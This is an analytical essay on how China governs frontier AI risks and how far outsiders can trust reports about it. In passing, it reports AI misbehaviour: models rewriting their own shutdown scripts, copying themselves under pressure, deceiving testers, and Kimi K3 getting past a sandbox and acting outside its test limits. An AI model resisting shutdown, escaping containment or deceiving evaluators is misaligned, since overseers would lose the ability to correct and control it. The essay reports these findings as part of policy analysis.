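The security and industry ministries have far more power than the people who study frontier risks. Security officials worry about advanced AI, but often because of what other countries might do with it. In his September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. A minister who sees the danger this way may want better cyber defences and stronger Chinese models.

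The government also wants people and businesses to use AI much more. A State Council plan from August 2025 set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can easily measure progress towards these targets, but they would struggle to show that they had prevented a loss of control. A local official who delays an AI project until better safety tests are available therefore has to explain the slower progress, with little evidence that the delay helped.

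TC260's text reflects this order of priorities. In version 3.0, the committee gives development and safety equal weight in one clause and calls innovation the "first priority" in the next. The committee warns about AI that improves itself, but companies are still pursuing it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

In its November 2025 report, CAICT, a state think tank, rated loss of control as a severe risk but a medium-to-low priority. CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that current systems are already likely to cause came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control ranked lower because it rated low on both likelihood and maturity.

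This method probably counts the same consideration twice. Loss of control seemed unlikely largely because the technology was immature, so a distant risk loses priority under both headings. The method also leaves out preparation time. If it takes five years to develop reliable ways of supervising a very capable system, waiting until the danger is likely means starting too late. CAICT partly recognised this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

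Its judgement about timing was not unusual among Chinese experts. In a lecture the following month, Zhang Ya-Qin, who had campaigned for a Chinese AI safety institute, estimated that truly autonomous, highly adaptive general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded benchmark. The 2025 report didn't discuss biological or chemical misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers.

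### Persuasion, events or the wish for control?

Expert persuasion best explains why an official framework included loss of control as early as September 2024. No dramatic accident had forced the subject on regulators by then, so they had to learn from others that an AI might copy itself and seek power. Chinese scientists had been telling officials this for months. But the evidence is circumstantial, since regulators could also have read foreign research themselves.

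Events explain the later changes better. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260's preface to version 2.0 attributed the update to breakthroughs in AI that were "beyond expectation", including powerful reasoning models. The incidents described in version 3.0 also suggest that events drove the changes. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Mythos put AI safety back on the agenda for US-China talks in May 2026. That August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past a sandbox run by Britain's AI safety institute, after which Chinese officials could no longer treat uncontrolled AI as a purely American problem.

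The response to the OpenClaw agent in early 2026 shows how quickly events can get government agencies to act. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. CNCERT followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title refers to the agent's nickname. TC260 then released a draft guide to using the agent safely. Researchers had written about the dangers of agents for years without getting such a fast response from so many agencies.

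Officials depend on technical experts to interpret incidents. A model rewriting a shutdown script, for example, could look like a software bug, an attack or an early sign of losing control. Experts who already have a test and a proposed standard are in a good position to influence policy when something goes wrong.

Officials found it easiest to accept concerns that fit the state's wish for control. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's. At a Politburo study session on 28 February 2025, Xi put AI safety within national security, and officials classed AI risks under public security along with disasters and food safety, according to Concordia AI. TC260's version 3.0 opens with a sentence from Xi's July 2026 speech, which 青原 also quotes. Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's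 supply of chips, an objection the state didn't need safety researchers to persuade it of.

But a wish for political control can't fully explain the framework. A government that cared only about its own power would have little reason to describe how models deceive testers, or to call for shared international rules on catastrophic AI risks, as TC260 does in version 3.0. Most likely, experts brought in the ideas, incidents made them urgent, and leaders accepted the parts that fitted their existing aims. Persuasion has therefore achieved most for measures that strengthen supervision and least where safety would mean slowing development.

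Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, thinks this could change because it did for climate. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he recalls that China long resisted binding limits on emissions, fearing they would hold back its growth. Some Chinese commentators described a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West. A turning point came when twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China itself. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and other effects already threatened the country's food security. In 2011, clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan.

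Chan concludes that Chinese leaders will act on severe AI risks when they see doing so as protecting China rather than meeting a foreign demand. They don't need to believe that superintelligence is close, since AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats are reason enough to act. This conclusion is useful to foreigners, and it suggests that a Chinese expert who can show how an AI agent might shut down a Chinese power grid will have more influence than one who repeats an American argument for a pause.

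The comparison with climate policy is imperfect because AI safety doesn't yet offer similarly large economic benefits. Clean technology gave China an export industry and reduced its dependence on imported oil and gas. Chan argues that these benefits can't fully explain China's climate policy, because the country is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. But they surely helped. Reliable AI agents may sell better than unreliable ones, but a company earns little from proving that its model won't resist shutdown.

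Climate policy also changed slowly. About nine years passed between the start of the government study and the 2011 plan, so a similar study of AI that began now would not affect a five-year plan until the mid-2030s. A serious accident could shorten this delay considerably, since officials responded to OpenClaw within weeks.

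## How far can outsiders trust what they hear about this work?

Outsiders can usually rely on what they hear about published tests, papers and rules, because others can check it. They have much less evidence for judging a visitor's account of what Chinese officials privately believe, or a Chinese group's account of what a company did with its advice.

### Reliance on Concordia AI

Concordia AI wants foreigners to know that China cares about frontier risks, and it also supplies much of the evidence that China does. It counts the safety papers, summarises the rules, ranks the models and briefs foreign companies. If it overstated something, journalists, podcasts and think tanks could repeat the error to English-language readers, and their reports would look like agreement among separate sources.

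Some of the other sources have ties to Concordia or to each other. Emmie Hine writes the China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly newsletter on many of the same topics. She also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and is an affiliate of Concordia AI, according to ChinaFile. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that two scientists who contributed to the Cyberspace Administration's content standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, two of the most cited American analysts of the subject. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone is biased, but they mean that the same claim in several sources may come from one group of colleagues.

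Listeners to Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, can't check what people told him on his trip to China in July 2026, because he promised not to name them. He paid for the trip himself and accepted only about half a dozen meals. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, sponsors the podcast, but Labenz is more sympathetic to China than Anthropic is.

The best reply to doubts about Concordia is that anyone can check many of its claims, though not all of them.

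| What Concordia AI reports | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The contents of laws and standards | Read the Chinese text, which is usually public |
| Who leads an official working group | Search for the names, which the newsletter prints in Chinese characters |
| What CAICT concluded in its 2025 safety report | Compare Jeffrey Ding's translation |
| The number of Chinese safety papers | Go through the public database and its selection rules |
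| How models rank on safety | Compare foreign tests, or repeat the public ones |
| Whether companies follow its advice | Usually impossible, unless the company publishes its policy |
| What officials say in private | Impossible |

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI. His translation of the main findings of CAICT's report gives English-language readers a second way to learn what the report says. The *China x AI Reference List August 2025 Update* (2025) is another starting point. It is a reading list by non-Chinese volunteers with backgrounds in China studies, who warn that some of the primary sources on it need more context to analyse.

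Concordia's model rankings also match foreign work. Labenz compared them with the results of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who tests how well models resist jailbreaks. Both put OpenAI's and Anthropic's models first, then Google's and xAI's, then Chinese models. A Beijing organisation skewing its results to please Chinese developers would hardly have ranked their models last.

Concordia also reports findings that weaken its own message. When it announced its first survey of the field, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, it wrote that China's governance tools were "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks". Two years later, it reported that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that a standard on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Anyone who reads Chinese can confirm both points in the law and the standard.

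The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned is harder to judge. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for it, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, is one of its five authors. Concordia AI points out that the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside testers need. This suggests experience, but the office did not check this assessment. The unflattering results are better evidence of independence, and a second tester with no contract could provide a stronger check than either by repeating the tests.

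### Silence on surveillance, censorship and military AI

No Chinese group can openly oppose the Communist Party and expect to keep working. Outsiders therefore can't treat a group's silence about surveillance, censorship or military AI as agreement with what the state does.

A blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu shows that people censor themselves even when they aren't criticizing the Party. Liu was describing a future in which AI brings about communism and raises living standards when he broke off, saying he was "worried this won't clear the censors", according to Zhang. A researcher with doubts about police use of face recognition will probably not write them down.

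Outsiders can learn little from a researcher's silence when critics rarely speak publicly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular Chinese researcher objects to mass surveillance. If only 2% of objectors ever say so in public, hearing nothing from the researcher lowers that chance to 49.5%. If half of objectors spoke up, as they might in a freer country, silence would lower it to 33%. Similarly, a reader learns little from praise for an official policy if critics would also have praised it.

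Colville argues that the problem goes further, because officials count political control as part of safety. In the sample test questions he examined, some academic research and public art count as possible "terrorism and extremism", and bad foreign opinion of China counts as a possible security risk. He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and gave a stock answer about the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives.

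Asking three models one question can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Larger tests had similar results, though. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes three European assessments which found that leading Chinese models also distort subjects outside China's domestic politics, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Colville adds that some definitions of catastrophic AI risk include helping authoritarian governments shape public opinion. Under those definitions, the behavior that lets a model pass China's safety tests can itself be dangerous.

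His argument is a strong description of what the state requires, but it doesn't discredit research on other dangers, such as whether a model rewrites its own shutdown script, which has nothing to do with Taiwan. Labenz considered the theory that "loss of control" in Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech just meant loss of social control, and judged it incomplete rather than wrong. Some scholars also find a permitted way to raise the forbidden subject. For example, the draft AI law from Nanjing University would limit the state's own use of AI.

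The research that nobody does is a bigger loss. Foreigners who want to know how Chinese models serve censorship will have to test the models themselves, as Colville did. Military AI is harder to study because outsiders can't get the systems to test. SCSP looked at public Chinese military doctrine, which made "intelligentization" a formal goal in 2019, and found little sign of anyone arguing for restraint. Concordia leaves military AI out of its main report, so anyone relying on that report could think China is more cautious about AI than it is.

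### Safety as diplomacy

China may gain from talking about AI safety whether or not the talk makes AI safer. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published in the American magazine War on the Rocks, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing treats AI governance as a tool of statecraft and can win diplomatic credit even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

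They describe three ways for China's approach to spread:

- International standards bodies. Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals with two of them, many on AI and the internet.
- Agreements with groups of countries, such as a planned AI safety network with South-East Asia.
- Exports. Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys Chinese data centres and takes Chinese advice may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules as well.

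The rules combine safety with censorship. Under one TC260 standard, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them are illegal or "negative". A country that adopted all of China's rules to stop chatbots from helping terrorists might also end up censoring political history. American companies would then have to build a censored version, leave the market or accept the damage to their reputation.

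Wong and Fedasiuk also count researchers as part of the campaign. One of their opening examples is a Capitol Hill panel where two Chinese experts spoke by video about China's contributions to AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment similarly describes a broad Chinese effort to rewrite global AI rules to suit "Beijing's authoritarian interests".

Wong and Fedasiuk both work at the American Enterprise Institute, and they worry mainly that American companies will lose foreign markets. They conclude that Washington should help write the rules, which is sensible advice whatever China's motives are. They offer little evidence about the quality of Chinese safety research, because that isn't their subject.

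Outsiders can judge technical results on their merits. If a Chinese team finds that a model copies itself under pressure, a sceptic in London can run the same test on an open-weight model, and the result won't depend on whether Chinese diplomats mentioned the paper at the United Nations. Many of the results also reflect badly on China, since they show that Chinese models resist shutdown or give way to determined attackers.

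A sound paper on deceptive models is not evidence that Beijing will restrict such models. A government could sincerely fund the research and still cite it in a speech just for show, so outsiders need separate evidence that the research is sound and that the government will act on it.

A harsher version of the charge is that China is trying to gain time for its companies to catch up. China trails the United States in computing power, so it would benefit if worried Americans slowed down. Wong and Fedasiuk don't argue this, but some facts are consistent with it. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa describes Chinese developers as "fast followers" that expect to borrow American work on alignment. A leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder is set on building artificial general intelligence.

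Beijing's behaviour in September 2026 doesn't fit the theory well. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry described the idea as fearmongering. A government that wanted Americans to pause would have encouraged them, perhaps with vague promises of its own. In his 2025 interview with Tse, Labenz also notes that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington had made them available, which is odd for a country that puts the AI race above everything else. That evidence is weaker, because China may have wanted to support its own chipmakers. As The Cognitive Revolution acknowledges, none of this rules out a hidden agenda.

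### Who the foreigners are talking to

The Chinese scientists who sign international statements may not be typical of scientists in China. Foreigners meet those who speak English, travel and already care about the subject, then describe their views as China's. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each main developer has five to ten safety staff, which would mean only 45 to 90 across nine leading companies. A visitor could meet all of them and still not know what their thousands of colleagues believe.

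Reporting from 2026 suggests that many Chinese people find stories of AI doom unconvincing. Lily Kuo of The New York Times, whose report also appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes a practical attitude to a rogue AI, which is that officials could switch it off, shut down the internet and round up whoever was responsible. People also told Labenz that the authorities could press cloud companies to drop a dangerous model, and he thinks the authorities could plausibly find a hidden operator by its use of electricity. But he points out that these powers stop at the border, so a model that China had removed from its own internet would still be on computers elsewhere.

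Even people in the field may not think about AI the way Americans do. Labenz asked a professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and was curious to hear that some Americans did. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans have long interpreted each new event as a step toward general intelligence, while China's leaders have not started from the conclusion that it is approaching. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect general intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. A Chinese engineer could therefore take AI risks seriously and still doubt that software alone would produce a sudden jump in AI capability.

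All this evidence comes from interviews and anecdotes. No survey with a sound sample seems to have asked Chinese engineers or officials how they rate the risk of losing control of AI. The 2024 online poll by The Paper isn't a good substitute, because most of its respondents were young and the question was unclear. To run a useful survey, researchers would need to define loss of control, reach ordinary staff at the main developers and convince them that nobody could trace their answers.

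Experts don't have to be typical to be worth hearing, however. American safety researchers are a minority in their own industry too. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three senior figures, including the heads of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Lab, selected partly because they were among the most outspoken on safety. It is good evidence that people at the top of the field discuss the danger in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, but it is no evidence of average opinion. Readers can safely conclude from such sources that some influential Chinese scientists are worried, but not that China as a whole is.

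### Chinese distrust of American warnings

Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of American AI companies. They see these companies warning about AI while asking Washington to restrict Chinese competitors, and conclude that the warnings are meant to hold China back.

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper that advised the American government to take tougher measures against China's AI development. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, attacked the paper in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development. Liu Shaoshan, a director at a Shenzhen AI institute, then suggested that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Liu's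 remarks appeared in the state-run Global Times and that some American investors and journalists have also questioned Amodei's motives.

The distrust has spread to engineers, which matters more than another hostile editorial. Zhang observes that Chinese technologists used to think they and their American counterparts shared both idealism and business sense. Many now believe that only anti-Chinese ideology drives the Americans. She thinks they underestimate the Americans' sincerity. When she explained to a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul that Amodei believes AI will bring enormous power and that democracies should therefore have it first, the man was baffled that Amodei had no further motive.

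Amodei can believe that AI is dangerous, want America to stay ahead and profit from export controls at the same time. His interests are a reason to check what he says, but they don't make it false. Commercial motives also don't explain well why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public. The incidents involve a Chinese company as well as American ones. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the limits of their tests, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

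Tests by Chinese groups are especially useful here. Concordia's assessment, which DeepSeek paid for, reported that a DeepSeek model sometimes rewrote its own shutdown scripts. A Chinese engineer who distrusts everything Anthropic publishes would find it hard to dismiss that result as an American plot.

### Tests for a claim about AI safety in China

Labenz reported after his visit that about half of China's leading AI companies (five out of ten) publish safety evaluations. The SemiAnalysis count relayed by China Economic Review is much bleaker, with published results for only 3.6% of models.

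Both numbers can be right. Labenz counts any company that has published evaluations, while SemiAnalysis counted every release since 2021. A developer that tests its best model but releases ten smaller versions without results therefore scores badly with SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also stopped counting on 15 September 2026, so it missed Tencent's system card for Hy4 and DeepSeek's release policy. Before repeating either number, a reader should check what the researchers counted and when they stopped.

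Some other questions are worth asking:

- What does "safety" cover? If a company says that its model passed a safety review, the review may have been mostly about political content.
- Where did the claim start? Five articles that cite one Concordia count are one source. A Chinese document, a foreign test and an interview with a company's engineer would be three.
- Does the English match the Chinese? In CnAISDA's launch proposals, only the English version mentioned thresholds.
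- Who is missing? DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments in December 2024, but AI Frontiers noticed that it was absent from the second round in July 2025. A headline about the growing number of signatories would have hidden this.
- Could the speaker safely have said the opposite? A Chinese professor can say that loss of control is unlikely, and CAICT has said much the same, so a professor who calls it urgent is giving a real opinion. A professor who praises the Party's leadership on AI may be, but nobody can tell.
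- What happened afterwards? A pledge is weak evidence on the day a company signs it. It becomes much stronger if the company later delays a model or publishes a bad result, and weaker if a deadline passes in silence, as it did for Zhipu, which had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework.
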